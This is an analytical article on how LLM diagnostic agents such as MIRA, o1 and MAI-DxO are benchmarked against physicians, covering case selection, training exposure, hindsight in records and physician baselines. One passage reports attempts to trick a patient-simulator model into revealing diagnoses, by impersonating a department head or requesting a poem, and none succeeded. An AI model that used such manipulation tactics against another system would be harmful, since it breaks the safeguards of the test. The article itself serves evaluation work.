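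Another reviewer asked the team to test MIRA on a sample of the excluded cases to see how it fails. Ferber and colleagues declined because they considered it unsound to score anyone on cases without the essential evidence. This is a good reason to leave out a pneumonia case with no chest imaging, but it does not apply to a patient whose file is complete and whose first diagnosis was wrong.

MIMIC-CDM has similar filters. Its patients with appendicitis were also fairly young, which may matter because Li and colleagues found that every system they tested did steadily worse as patients' age increased.

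### Patients who could go home

Two reviewers of MIRA pointed out that the hospital had admitted every patient in the study. People with pneumonia or a small pulmonary embolism can often be treated at home, and an agent that admits everyone would fill beds with people who don't need them. Ferber and colleagues agreed, but MIMIC-IV has no recorded history or physical examination for people who went home from the emergency department.

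The team therefore created 80 new cases, using MIMIC-IV records as templates. A board-certified physician supervised as they wrote or adjusted the histories, examinations, test results and medication lists. Half of the patients had pneumonia and half had pulmonary embolism. For both diseases, physicians use a simple score to judge whether a patient can safely go home, and the team used these scores to determine the correct decisions. A modified version of MIRA had to diagnose each patient and then decide whether to admit or discharge them. It was not told to use the scores.

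| | Needed admission | Admitted by MIRA | Could go home | Sent home by MIRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 18 | 18 | 22 | 19 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 20 | 20 | 20 | 14 |

MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed admission. Its only errors were cautious ones, unnecessarily admitting nine of the 42 patients who did not. But even if MIRA missed 8% of patients who needed admission overall, it would still miss none in about one of every 20 groups of 38.

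The experiment answers the reviewers' question about severity, at least for invented cases in which an established score determines the decision. It does not measure false diagnoses, because all 80 patients had one of the two diseases. The study still included nobody with a cough but no pneumonia, or with chest pain from a strained muscle.

### One academic hospital

Beth Israel Deaconess is a large teaching hospital that receives difficult cases from elsewhere. A reviewer noted that several of MIRA's patients had a Whipple operation, a major procedure for pancreatic cancer that few hospitals perform often. Ferber and colleagues replied that pancreatic cancer made up only 4% of the cases and that the other seven diseases are common in emergency departments.

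This addresses the choice of diseases but not differences between hospitals. Radiologists elsewhere may write shorter reports, physicians may order fewer tests, and patients may arrive at a later stage of illness. Another reviewer suggested running MIRA on several thousand more cases, especially from outside MIMIC-IV, and having the LLM judge score them. The team declined, noting that related studies had used fewer than its 574 cases, and released the code so that others could extend the test.

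The best evidence from another country is Ren and colleagues' test of DxEvolve at a hospital in China. But that test compared two ways of using the same models, so it doesn't show whether a model that is more accurate than physicians at one hospital would also be more accurate at a new one.

### One thousand random admissions

Choosing patients at random avoids selecting them by disease. *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients* (Sarvari and Al-fagih, 2025) compared 18 language models on 1,000 randomly selected MIMIC-IV admissions. The patients had an average of 14.4 diagnosis codes each, and the models had to find as many of the recorded conditions as they could. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with a "hit rate" of 97.4%.

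The hit rate is a form of sensitivity, but it covers fewer than half of the patients' 14,403 diagnosis codes. An LLM judge checked whether the model had named each diagnosis or a closely related one. If it had not, the judge decided whether the model could have inferred the diagnosis from the data, and excluded it from the calculation if not. Many exclusions were justified, because some codes, such as the one for unemployment, were not diagnoses, and the files lacked medication lists and physical examinations.

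| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 5,767 | 4,630 |
| Misses | 154 | 415 |
| Left out of the calculation | 8,482 | 9,358 |
| Hit rate | 97.4% | 91.8% |
| Hits as a share of all codes | 40.0% | 32.1% |

The number of excluded codes differs between models, although the patients were the same. A diagnosis the model named counts as a hit, but one it missed can be excluded as impossible to infer, which raises the hit rate. The hit rate also depended on the judge. GPT-4.1 scored 99.8% when GPT-4 Turbo judged it and 96.8% when it judged itself. In one case, GPT-4 Turbo accepted a dangerous heart rhythm as found because the model had mentioned heart failure, which can cause it.

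Sarvari and Al-fagih did not count false positives. They reasoned that a billing record omits many real conditions, so a diagnosis missing from the record may still be correct. That is reasonable, but it means a model isn't penalized for listing diseases the patient doesn't have. The study also had no physician baseline. It shows that models can find many of the conditions in a complicated patient's file, but not how many false diagnoses they also give.

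### ER-Reason

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) includes patients who went home. Its dataset covers 3,984 visits to the emergency department of a large academic medical centre between March 2022 and March 2024. The visits involved 395 different complaints, most commonly abdominal pain, shortness of breath and chest pain.

The best of eight models, GPT-5.2 Thinking, gave the exact diagnosis code for 39.9% of the visits. An exact match is strict because a code can specify details such as the side of the body. But the score rose only to 45.1% when the team accepted any diagnosis in the correct one of 530 broader categories, so most of the errors involved more than such details. Mehandru and colleagues did not compare the models with physicians on this task, and physicians might also score far below 100% against the same codes.

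*MedGuideX* reports results for the same models on ER-Reason and on the full-information version of MIMIC-CDM.

| Model | MIMIC-CDM | ER-Reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 90.1% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.0 | 85.1% | 33.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.6% | 34.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 74.6% | 34.4% |

All four models scored at least 40 points lower on ER-Reason than on MIMIC-CDM. The wider range of patients can't explain the whole drop, because ER-Reason also has far more possible answers and uses different records. The change in ranking is more informative, because DeepSeek-V4 was the best of the four on MIMIC-CDM and clearly the worst on ER-Reason. The highest score on four abdominal diseases therefore did not predict which model would do best on a broad mix of patients.

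Mehandru and colleagues also measured how often a model got both the diagnosis and the decision to admit or discharge right. The eight models did so for 72% to 87% of seriously ill patients, but for only 9% to 52% of patients with milder problems, almost all of whom a good system should send home. GPT-5.2 scored highest on the serious cases, at 87.4%, but only 37.0% on the mild ones.

These percentages must rest on a looser standard than choosing the right one of the 530 categories, because GPT-5.2's successes in this analysis would amount to 59% of all visits, but it chose the right category for only 43%. Even so, the models did much better with patients who resemble those in MIMIC-CDM and the MIRA study than with patients whom both datasets leave out.

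### Training exposure

A model's score may also fail to carry over to new patients if its training data included the test cases or text derived from them. This possibility is called training exposure. If the training data included a patient's discharge summary, for example, the model may have learned to connect that patient's history or blood results with the diagnosis at the end.

Access to MIMIC-IV is restricted, but researchers have worked with it for years and built many smaller datasets from it. Li and colleagues' collection includes every emergency visit that led to admission, so its training portion probably contains many of the patients in MIMIC-CDM. Anyone who trained a model on that portion and tested it on MIMIC-CDM would be testing it partly on patients from its training data. Records also pass through companies' servers. Sarvari and Al-fagih sent theirs to models from several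 companies, under settings meant to keep the companies from training on them.

Companies such as OpenAI do not disclose their training data in enough detail to show whether it included MIMIC-IV records. Ferber and colleagues added a warning about this after one of the MIRA reviewers asked for it. They think the records were unlikely to be included because access to MIMIC-IV requires registration, but they can't rule it out, and they say the reported accuracy may be an upper bound.

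Researchers have two main tests for exposure. In a verbatim reproduction test, they give the model the beginning of a record and check whether it continues with the record's exact words. In a membership inference test, they try to work out whether the model trained on a given record, often by checking whether it predicts the text unusually well.

Both tests have shown that memorisation is possible. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) reports from earlier work that models trained on clinical text can leak what they have memorised. In language models generally, leakage increases with model size and with the number of copies of a text in the training data. The number of copies matters for MIMIC-IV because the same notes appear in several derived datasets. But results from models that researchers deliberately trained on patient records do not show that GPT-4o or any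 other commercial model saw these cases.

Li and colleagues tested whether the models in their study had memorised MIMIC text verbatim. Such a test can reveal exposure but can't rule it out, because a model may have learned to link a set of findings to a diagnosis without being able to recite the record. Membership inference, which tests whether a record was in the training data, is also harder with commercial models because companies often withhold the probabilities needed for the most informative tests.

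Earlier exposure to the files can only help the model in a comparison with physicians, because the physicians in the 2024 and MIRA studies had not seen the files before. The physicians did have experience with other patients, but that experience would also help them diagnose a new patient, and a memorised diagnosis would not.

MIRA would need to have memorised roughly 44% of the 311 shared cases for memorisation to explain its whole lead over the board-certified physicians. The physicians missed 68 of these cases, and MIRA missed 30 fewer. If MIRA would also have missed 68 without any exposure to the cases, it would need to have memorised the diagnosis in 30 of those 68, and the same share of all 311 if it memorised cases at random. Exposure on that scale seems unlikely for a restricted dataset, although a smaller amount could have widened the lead. A single memorised case would be enough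 to explain DxEvolve's lead over the physicians of 2024.

Exposure to a hospital's records could also help a model that has no memory of the test patients. After training on 113,814 MIMIC-IV visits by other patients, Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.51 out of 1 on Li and colleagues' main measure, which combines finding the recorded diagnoses with avoiding others. The much larger GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored no higher than 0.40. Some of Qwen's advantage probably reflects better use of the evidence, since copying the diagnoses of the most similar earlier patient scored only 0.13. But the model may also have learned how this hospital words its reports and chooses its codes, and the study didn't include a second hospital to check this. Records from a hospital that has never released its data would test for both problems, provided that physicians diagnosed the same patients.

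## Whether the model sees what a clinician would see

A model that never trained on a patient's file can still have an advantage over the clinician at the bedside if the file contains information that nobody had at the time. Its score then depends partly on information it would not have in practice. The size of the problem depends on when a hospital would consult the model. A model used for a second opinion after the test results are back would have nearly everything in the file, but one used at triage, when a nurse decides how soon a physician must see each patient, would have only a few lines.

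### One patient at four points in time

The man in the earlier example comes to the emergency department on Monday evening with pain around the navel and has an inflamed appendix removed on Tuesday. The table lists what the staff know at four points. It also shows what a case summary would contain if researchers built it like a MIMIC-CDM case, taking the history and examination from the discharge summary and the test results from the hospital's database tables.

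| Stage | What the staff know | What reaches the case summary |
|---|---|---|
| Triage, Monday 7 p.m. | Age and sex, "stomach pain", temperature and pulse, how he arrived, the nurse's first guess and estimate of urgency | The complaint, but not the guess or the urgency |
| First examination, 8 p.m. | A rambling account of the day, including a bad oyster and a pain that has "moved a bit"; an abdomen that is tender on the right | A shortened account and the examination |
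| After the tests, 11 p.m. | A high white cell count, a normal urine test and a CT scan that shows a widened appendix | The results and the radiologist's description of the scan, but not the radiologist's conclusion |
| Discharge, Wednesday | What the surgeon saw, the pathologist's report and how he recovered | Not the diagnosis, but the history comes from someone who knew it |

The staff work through the rows of this table over about two days and have to act at each one. At 7 p.m. the nurse decides whether the man can wait, and at 8 p.m. the physician decides whether he needs a CT scan. In the full-information setting, a model receives the middle two rows at once and makes neither decision. In MIMIC-CDM's sequential setting, the model still receives the whole history, as the resident wrote it on Wednesday, before making its first request. MIRA started closer to triage, with only the main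 complaint.

Zhu and colleagues found a 20-point advantage for histories from discharge summaries, but hindsight probably accounts for part of it.

### The work a case summary has already done

A patient's written history depends on which questions the physician chose to ask. Few patients volunteer that their pain began in one place and settled in another, so a physician who is considering appendicitis asks about it. A model that reads "pain migrated to the right lower quadrant" in the record gets this information without having to decide to ask for it.

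The resident who wrote the summary then judged what mattered. By Wednesday, the summary omits the oyster and gives the movement of the pain its own sentence. This kind of editing removes the details most likely to mislead a reader. It may help a model more than it would help a physician, since the models of 2024 often did better when Hager and colleagues left findings out.

A physician also had to press on the man's abdomen, feel the muscles tighten and judge that he was not tensing them on purpose before writing "tender in the right lower quadrant with guarding". A less experienced physician might have written "mild diffuse tenderness". In both MIMIC-CDM and the MIRA study, the model requests an examination and receives the text of one that a physician performed. Ferber and colleagues acknowledge that the treating physicians may also have relied on impressions from meeting the patient that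 they did not record.

A radiologist similarly converted the scan, looking through a long series of images, finding the appendix among loops of bowel and measuring it. The model receives the measurement. Most of the appendicitis reports in MIMIC-CDM directly describe an abnormal appendix, so the radiologist had often done the hardest part of the diagnosis.

Adam Rodman, an internist at Beth Israel Deaconess who studies these models, made the same distinction in an interview with Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* He considers the models very good at integrating information that a physician has selected, or at collecting a history in conversation, but poor at the rest of the work, such as examining a patient, hearing hesitation in a voice or calling other people for more information.

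The tests can still be useful. A hospital could have physicians do the same work and pass their notes to a model, and Ferber and colleagues expect people to go on examining patients for the foreseeable future. But those notes would be the ones from Monday evening, which still mention the oyster. The resulting accuracy would also depend on both the physicians and the model, so it would not measure what the model could do without them.

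### What a replayed record cannot do

Sequential tests remove some of this help because the model has to decide what to request. The 2024 models scored 11 to 13 points lower when they had to make those decisions. But the program running such a test can only return results from what one hospital did for that patient.

A replayed hospital record has no results for tests that nobody performed, which puts a model at a disadvantage if it would have reached the diagnosis through one of those tests. The missing results can also make a model that orders too many tests look better than it is. In a hospital, an unnecessary CT scan may show a harmless cyst and send the physicians in the wrong direction. In a replayed record, an unnecessary scan usually returns nothing, so it can't mislead the model. One reviewer of the MIRA paper proposed an experiment to address this. A clinician would play the part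 of the record system, inventing plausible results for tests that the hospital had not done and adding delays and shortages.

The tests that are available also reveal what the treating physicians suspected. Ferber and colleagues kept patients only if the record contained the evidence needed for their diagnosis, such as a lipase result for pancreatitis. Suppose that pancreatitis accounts for 20% of the patients in a test, and that 60% of the other patients also have a lipase result. If a model requests lipase and receives any value at all, the probability of pancreatitis rises before the model considers the number:

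0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 0.29

If the reply is "N/A", the probability falls to zero. A physician in an emergency department gets no such clue, because the laboratory will measure lipase in anyone's blood. The physicians in the MIRA study received the same replies as MIRA, but they requested fewer blood tests, so they had fewer of these clues. No published result shows that MIRA or any other model used these clues. Researchers could check by giving a model only the list of tests in each file, without the values, and counting how often it names the disease.

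Finally, nothing in a replayed record changes with time or treatment. Ferber and colleagues return only the earliest result of each test, so every patient appears to MIRA as a new, untreated arrival. The result comes back at once, even if the hospital obtained it many hours after the patient came in. A surgeon who is unsure about appendicitis can examine the patient again later, and a physician who gives fluids can see whether the pulse slows, but MIRA can do neither. In their reply to the reviewers, Ferber and colleagues describe an agent that adapts to "dynamically changing patient data", but only the agent's knowledge of the patient changes during a case.

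Waiting for the next test cannot harm the patient in a replayed record, so the evaluation does not show whether a model would recognise that a patient is too ill to wait.

### The simulated patient in the MIRA study

MIRA had to question a patient simulator, which is closer to an emergency visit than reading a finished history. But the simulator answers from the history in the discharge summary, and one reviewer objected that such summaries are coherent narratives written after the fact. The reviewer argued that this makes the simulator a "perfect historian", which presents symptoms more clearly and logically than a real patient would, and that this "leakage of coherence" might have inflated MIRA's performance.

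In response to concerns about the simulator, Ferber and colleagues audited all 933 conversations from the comparison with physicians. Each of the 311 cases had three conversations, one with MIRA and one with a physician from each group. They looked for any point at which the simulator disclosed the diagnosis, or a conclusion that a patient would not know on arrival, and found none. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the rate of such disclosures is 0.4%.

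In 31 conversations (3.3%), the simulator mentioned earlier medical work-up, most often in diseases such as pancreatic cancer, where patients commonly arrive with some results. A real patient would probably mention these too. These mentions can't explain MIRA's lead over the board-certified physicians, because MIRA and the physicians were equally accurate on pancreatic cancer.

The team ran several further checks:

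- They tried 11 ways of tricking the simulator into naming a diagnosis, such as claiming to be the head of the department or asking for a poem about the patient's possible diseases. None of the 880 attempts succeeded.
- They reworded questions from the conversations and asked them again. A physician compared 622 pairs of answers and found the same content in 99.4%.
- The same physician checked the answers against the written history. They agreed with it in 99.3% of cases for the original questions and 99.1% for the reworded ones.

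These results rule out the crudest explanation for MIRA's accuracy, that the simulated patients gave the answer away. They do not address the reviewer's objection about coherence. The 99% agreement is with the text that the reviewer considered too tidy, so a simulator that follows it more faithfully passes on more of the hindsight. In their instructions to the language model that helped with this check, Ferber and colleagues cautioned that the written history might include examination findings, test results or later events that the patient could not have known about. Real patients are also less consistent than the simulated ones, which gave the same answer 99.4% of the time, because they forget, misdate things and tell the nurse and the physician different stories.

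The check also counted an answer as faithful if it denied a symptom or disease that the written history did not mention. But the history may omit something because nobody asked about it or the resident left it out. The man with appendicitis would have described the oyster if asked whether he had eaten anything unusual. A simulator working from Wednesday's summary could answer "no" to the same question and pass the check.

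Ferber and colleagues also tried to measure how much of what the simulated patient said was relevant to the diagnosis. They split the patient's side of 80 of MIRA's conversations, ten for each disease, into 1,344 statements, and a physician who knew the diagnosis marked the relevant ones. The share ranged from 23% for pneumonia to 43% for pancreatitis, so the simulator did not just list clues. In the appendicitis conversations, though, the patient had made every relevant statement by the halfway point. The team calls relevance extremely subjective, and the analysis included no conversations with real patients, so it is unclear whether 43% is high or low.

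The reviewer accepted that the checks suggested the simulator was robust, but added that only a prospective trial could fully remove the limitation. The same objection applies to the agent Zhang and colleagues tested on MIMIC-CDM. The simulated patient in that test, adapted from MIRA's, is given only the main complaint, a summary of the history and, where available, the patient's medications.

### An experiment with emergency notes

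The best evidence against the worry about hindsight comes from an experiment that used no discharge summaries. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave a model the notes that staff had written by three successive points in a patient's care. The article also covers five experiments with written cases.

An earlier version, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), describes how they obtained the records. They drew 80 patients at random from a two-week period at Beth Israel Deaconess. All had come through the emergency department and gone on to the general medical ward or the medical intensive care unit. The final article covers 76 of them. The text at each point came straight from the EHR:

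- At triage, it was what the nurse had recorded: age, sex, main complaint, a presumptive diagnosis, a short note, the level of urgency, the means of arrival and the vital signs.
- At the end of the emergency visit, it was the emergency physician's history, examination and reasoning, with the laboratory results and imaging reports.
- At admission, it was the receiving team's history and examination, together with its assessment and plan.

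OpenAI's o1, GPT-4o and two attending internists (senior internal medicine physicians who can practise without supervision) received the same text. Each gave up to five possible diagnoses for every patient at every point. Two other attending internists had read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and agreed on a final diagnosis. They then scored each list from 0 to 5, where 4 or 5 meant that it contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it. This scoring is more lenient than in MIMIC-CDM, where only the first answer counts, but the patients here could have any disease.

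The table shows the percentage of lists that scored 4 or 5. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published percentages and the 76 cases using Wilson's method.

| Point of care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (56–77) | 55.3% (44–66) | 50.0% (39–61) |
| End of the emergency visit | 72.4% (61–81) | 61.8% (51–72) | 52.6% (42–63) |
| Admission | 81.6% (71–89) | 78.9% (69–87) | 69.7% (59–79) |

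Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at the first two points but not at admission, where o1 was two cases ahead of the first physician. The differences can be significant even though the intervals overlap, because everyone diagnosed the same patients and a paired comparison is more sensitive. The interval for a paired gap depends on how many cases only one of the two diagnosed correctly, which can't be worked out from the percentages. If o1 and the first physician had about as many such cases as MIRA and the board-certified physicians did, o1's lead of nine cases at triage would come from about 12 cases that only o1 got right and 3 that only the physician got right. The interval for the gap of 11.8 points would then run from about 2 to 21 points.

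At triage, where there is the least information, o1 was ahead of the two internists by nine and 13 cases. At the end of the emergency visit, it was ahead by eight and 15. These figures hardly support the point Brodeur and colleagues stress, that o1's lead was widest at triage. More strikingly, o1 scored higher with only the nurse's entries than either internist did with the emergency physician's notes and the test results.

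### Whether the scorers knew which lists came from o1

Physicians and language models write differently, so the team had to disguise the lists. As the earlier version explains, a program extracted the diagnoses and a language model spelled out the abbreviations, so that every answer became a plain ranked list. An emergency physician compared 100 disguised lists with the originals and found one error, which the team corrected by hand.

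The scorers also tried to guess the source of each list. One chose "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and the other for 94.4%. Brodeur and colleagues report that the two guessed correctly for 15.2% and 3.1%, and call the blinding successful. But if these percentages refer to all the lists, the first scorer guessed for 16.4% and was right more than nine times out of ten, so this scorer could apparently recognise some of the lists. At that rate, about a dozen lists from each source would be recognisable at each point. Favouritism by one of the two scorers would have had to change the result for a large share of those recognisable lists to produce o1's leads at the first two points.

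Chance variation in the scoring is a larger concern. The two scorers gave the same score to only 54% of the lists (kappa 0.51). They settled their disagreements by discussion, according to the earlier version.

### What the emergency notes settle

Two objections to tests on case summaries do not apply to this experiment. The notes date from the time of care, so nobody had rewritten the history to fit a known diagnosis, and the team did not select patients by disease. o1 still did better than both physicians at the two earlier points, so a model's lead does not have to come from hindsight in a discharge summary. Rodman, a senior author, told NPR that the big conclusion was that the model works with "messy real-world data".

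Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* describes a patient in the study who had a blood clot in the lungs and got worse after first improving. The medical team suspected that the medication was failing. The model correctly attributed the decline to the patient's history of lupus, which can inflame the heart. That history was in the notes, but no one had highlighted it.

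But clinicians wrote those notes, as Kristen Panthagani, a physician training in emergency medicine, points out in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (You Can Know Things). o1 worked from what the emergency team had collected and did not interview or examine anyone or choose any tests. The notes also included the team's opinions. The nurse's entries contained a presumptive diagnosis, and the later notes contained the physicians' reasoning. The two internists read these opinions too, so comparing o1 with them is fair. However, the comparison does not show how much o1 added to what the treating team already thought, because it left out the team's own diagnoses.

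Panthagani also objects that an emergency physician's first concern at triage is whether the patient has something that could kill them, not what the final diagnosis will be. The physician therefore lists a heart attack ahead of heartburn even when heartburn is more likely. A better measure would be how often the model misses a deadly disease. Brodeur and colleagues measured something similar, but in 18 written training cases. From the triage information, an early version of o1 listed a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a physician must not miss, which was not significantly more than GPT-4, attending physicians or residents listed.

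The sample also came only from the medical ward and the medical intensive care unit, while patients with appendicitis or cholecystitis often go to a surgical ward. The result therefore provides little evidence about the patients who make up most of MIMIC-CDM. It is also unclear which patients o1 got wrong. Wei Xing, a statistician quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, notes that the errors might be concentrated among elderly people, those who do not speak English or those with unusual symptoms. The first notes on these patients are often the least detailed.

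Longer records could also be difficult for the model. Rodman told NPR that it would probably not have done so well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

The notes also come from the hospital that supplied MIMIC-IV. The 76 files are not public, so o1 is unlikely to have trained on them, but it could have learned the hospital's writing style if MIMIC-IV notes ever reached its training data. In many of these cases, a resident and an attending physician both wrote notes on the patient. A hospital where one physician writes a three-line note would give a model much less information.

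## What the physician baseline represents

The test on emergency notes compared o1 with two internists, not emergency physicians. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reported a triage score of 55% for physicians, but this was the better internist's score alone.

The fourth premise is that the physician baseline score is close to what physicians of the relevant kind achieve when they see patients in person. This depends on which physicians took part, what task they did and what help they had.

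### The ten physicians compared with MIRA

Ferber and colleagues first recruited six physicians. Four were residents. One had just passed the German licensing exam, two had a year and a half of experience, and one had five years. The other two were a radiologist with 12 years of experience and a specialist in blood diseases and cancer with 15 years. The study provided scans as written reports, so the radiologist could not use a radiologist's main skill, reading scans.

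The reviewers objected to this group more strongly than to almost anything else. According to the *Peer Review File*, one reviewer pointed out that none of the six was board-certified in emergency medicine. Another wanted the abstract to say that the agent had outperformed "a cohort of six physicians", because such a small and mixed group could not represent physicians in general.

Ferber and colleagues replied that Germany has no board certification in emergency medicine. Residents provide most of the care in German emergency departments, and board-certified internists, surgeons or anaesthetists supervise them. In response to the objection, the team added four board-certified physicians from a German university hospital, who had 7 to 11 years of experience, including some in emergency care. The article's main comparison is now with these four.

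The new group is a clear improvement, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The patients were treated in Boston, and the United States does have specialists in emergency medicine. Neither group included such a specialist, or any physician who worked in the American system. Experience in a different country's hospitals may matter, as it may have in the 2024 reader study.

The first group may also have been less experienced than the German staff it was meant to represent. In one reply, Ferber and colleagues describe the typical emergency department resident as two to four years into training, but three of their four residents had less than two years. The residents also worked alone, whereas in a German hospital they could have called a supervisor about a difficult patient, so such a department would probably score higher than their 71.1%.

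The board-certified group scored 78.1% on the same cases. Based on the same set of answers, MIRA's lead was therefore about 10 points over one group and 17 over the other.

### Why 311 cases do not make up for four physicians

Within each group, each physician worked on a separate random share of the 311 cases. The four board-certified physicians had about 78 cases each, and the six in the mixed group had about 52 each.

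More cases give a more precise estimate of how accurate these particular physicians are, but no information about physicians who did not take part. Suppose the true accuracy of board-certified physicians on such cases varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 8 points. The mean of four physicians chosen at random then has a standard error of 8 ÷ √4 = 4 points, even if each diagnoses a million patients. With 21 physicians, the standard error would be 1.7 points.

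Statisticians call this problem clustering. Results from the same physician tend to resemble each other, because someone who rarely orders a lipase test will miss pancreatitis again and again. The design effect measures how much clustering inflates the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of cases per physician, and *ρ* is the correlation between two results from the same physician. If *ρ* is 0, the results are independent and the design effect is 1. If *ρ* is 1, all of a physician's cases have the same result, so 78 cases from one physician provide no more information than a single case.

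Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative. The table shows this number for the board-certified group, with *m* = 78, and the correspondingly wider confidence interval for MIRA's lead of 9.6 points. The values of *ρ* are illustrative and do not come from the study.

| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent cases | 95% interval for MIRA's lead (points) |
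|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 311 | 4.6 to 14.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.77 | 176 | 3.0 to 16.3 |
| 0.02 | 2.54 | 122 | 1.7 to 17.6 |
| 0.05 | 4.85 | 64 | −1.4 to 20.7 |

Even a small correlation matters when each physician handles so many cases. The interval reaches zero at a *ρ* of about 0.035. At that value, MIRA's lead would vary across physicians with a standard deviation of about 8 points, which would not be surprising. These intervals are still too narrow, because four physicians are too few to show reliably how much physicians vary.

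The lead over the mixed group is much harder to explain this way. With 52 cases per physician and a gap of about 17 points, the interval would include zero only if *ρ* were at least about 0.18. MIRA also outperformed two groups with no members in common, so chance in recruitment could explain the result only if both groups happened to be weaker than usual.

Ferber and colleagues did allow for clustering elsewhere in the study, when they checked 468 prescriptions for 56 patients. They calculated the confidence intervals by resampling patients, because prescriptions for the same patient are related.

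The team deliberately gave each physician different cases, because several physicians in a hospital do not work up the same patient in parallel and because the team thought overlapping answers would make it unclear which physician to compare with MIRA. But comparing MIRA with the physicians' average does not require choosing one physician. If several physicians had diagnosed each patient, the study could have shown how much of the variation came from the physicians and how much from the cases.

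### A task suited to an agent

One reviewer accepted that MIRA and the physicians had done the same task, but described it as "optimized for an AI agent not a human". The reviewer worried that readers would conclude that MIRA would also do better than physicians at their normal work, which involves much more than a record system.

Ferber and colleagues answered that they had designed the study to put MIRA and the physicians on equal terms. Both had the same catalogue of tests and treatments, and the team modelled the physicians' screen on commercial record software. If anything, they argued, the rules were stricter for MIRA, which had to finish within 20 turns, while the physicians had no limit. They agreed that direct contact with patients is a fundamental part of medicine, but said they had set out to study only the part that takes place in the record system.

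Following the same rules can still take very different amounts of effort. A physician who is tired of ticking a separate box for every blood test gains little from extra turns.

In an early version of the study, the team measured how many of each patient's regular medications MIRA and the physicians had entered at admission. MIRA matched 94.6% and the first group of physicians 5.1%. Some physicians had written "continue home medications", a normal instruction in an emergency department, which the scoring counted as no match. The team had asked for a full list, but the reviewer who raised the problem thought the gap measured compliance with instructions rather than clinical competence.

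Ferber and colleagues then changed the scoring to accept the phrase. Under the new rule, the board-certified group differed from the hospital's record in 11.5% of decisions. The two figures come from different physicians, but the shorthand probably accounts for most of the original gap of almost 90 points.

Diagnostic accuracy has no equally obvious flaw, since physicians do write down diagnoses. It is hard to tell whether the screen held them back in other ways. A reviewer suggested asking them to rate the realism of the simulation and describe how it differed from their normal work. The team declined because too much time had passed for reliable answers, and argued that the simulation was realistic because the physicians had completed the tasks successfully. This argument is weak because people can also complete unrealistic tasks.

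### MAI-DxO and its 304 journal cases

The most widely reported gap between a model and physicians comes from a different kind of case. Nori, Daswani and colleagues, all at Microsoft AI, first described the system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), in a 2025 preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. *Science* published the study on 22 October 2026.

The test, SDBench, consists of 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The journal selects these cases because they are difficult and instructive. Each begins with a summary of two or three sentences. In one, a 29-year-old woman was admitted with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around the tonsils, which antimicrobial drugs had not relieved. After reading the summary, the physician or model can ask questions, order tests or end the case by committing to a diagnosis.

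A language model called the Gatekeeper, which has the full published case, answers the requests. It follows rules that physicians wrote:

- It gives out a finding only in response to a specific question or order, and turns down vague requests.
- It does not interpret results or offer hints.
- It reveals a finding that would prove the diagnosis only if someone orders the exact test for it.
- If the article does not mention a requested test, it invents a plausible result that fits the rest of the case and does not reveal that the result is invented.

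The last rule is the main difference from MIRA's simulated hospital, which replies "N/A" instead. Nori and colleagues had tried a similar reply in early trials and found that it showed people when they were on the wrong track and discouraged reasonable lines of investigation. Ferber and colleagues defend "N/A" in their replies to reviewers, arguing that an invented result has to be consistent with all the patient's diseases and drugs and is very hard to check. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies for SDBench, flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none had given away the diagnosis.

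MAI-DxO has one language model play five roles. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another chooses the tests that would best distinguish them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and a fifth checks the others' work. Together, they decide whether to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis.

In one case, a hospital patient being treated for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, working without the five roles, treated a reaction to antibiotics as a likely cause, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO, also running on o3, listed poisons available in the hospital as possible causes, requested information about hand sanitiser, and confirmed the diagnosis with a few tests, for $795.

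In the preprint, the most accurate version of MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 85.5% of the cases, compared with 78.6% for o3 alone and an average of 19.9% for the physicians. Most of the lead over physicians therefore came from o3, the underlying model, while the five roles mainly reduced the cost. One version of MAI-DxO scored 79.9% at about $2,400 per case, compared with $7,850 for o3 alone and $2,963 for the physicians.

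An LLM judge scored the diagnoses from 1 to 5 and counted a 4 or 5 as correct. When physicians scored 112 of the same answers, half from MAI-DxO and half from people, they disagreed with the judge on five. In four of these, they thought the judge's score was too low. Scoring errors cannot explain a gap of more than 60 points.

### What the physicians in SDBench were allowed to do

For the preprint, the team recruited 21 physicians from the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years of experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The physicians questioned the Gatekeeper through a text chat and worked on the 56 most recent cases, completing about 36 each. Unlike in the MIRA study, many physicians diagnosed the same cases, so the results show how widely their accuracy varied. The best physician diagnosed 41% correctly, twice the average.

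The physicians could not use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. Nori and colleagues explained that a search might have turned up the answer, since the published cases are online, and that some search engines now display summaries written by AI. They wanted to measure what the physicians themselves could do.

The physicians had no time limit on a case, but the team asked them to complete as many as they could during the study period. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. A physician with a single baffling patient would normally spend longer, read about the unusual findings and ask a colleague.

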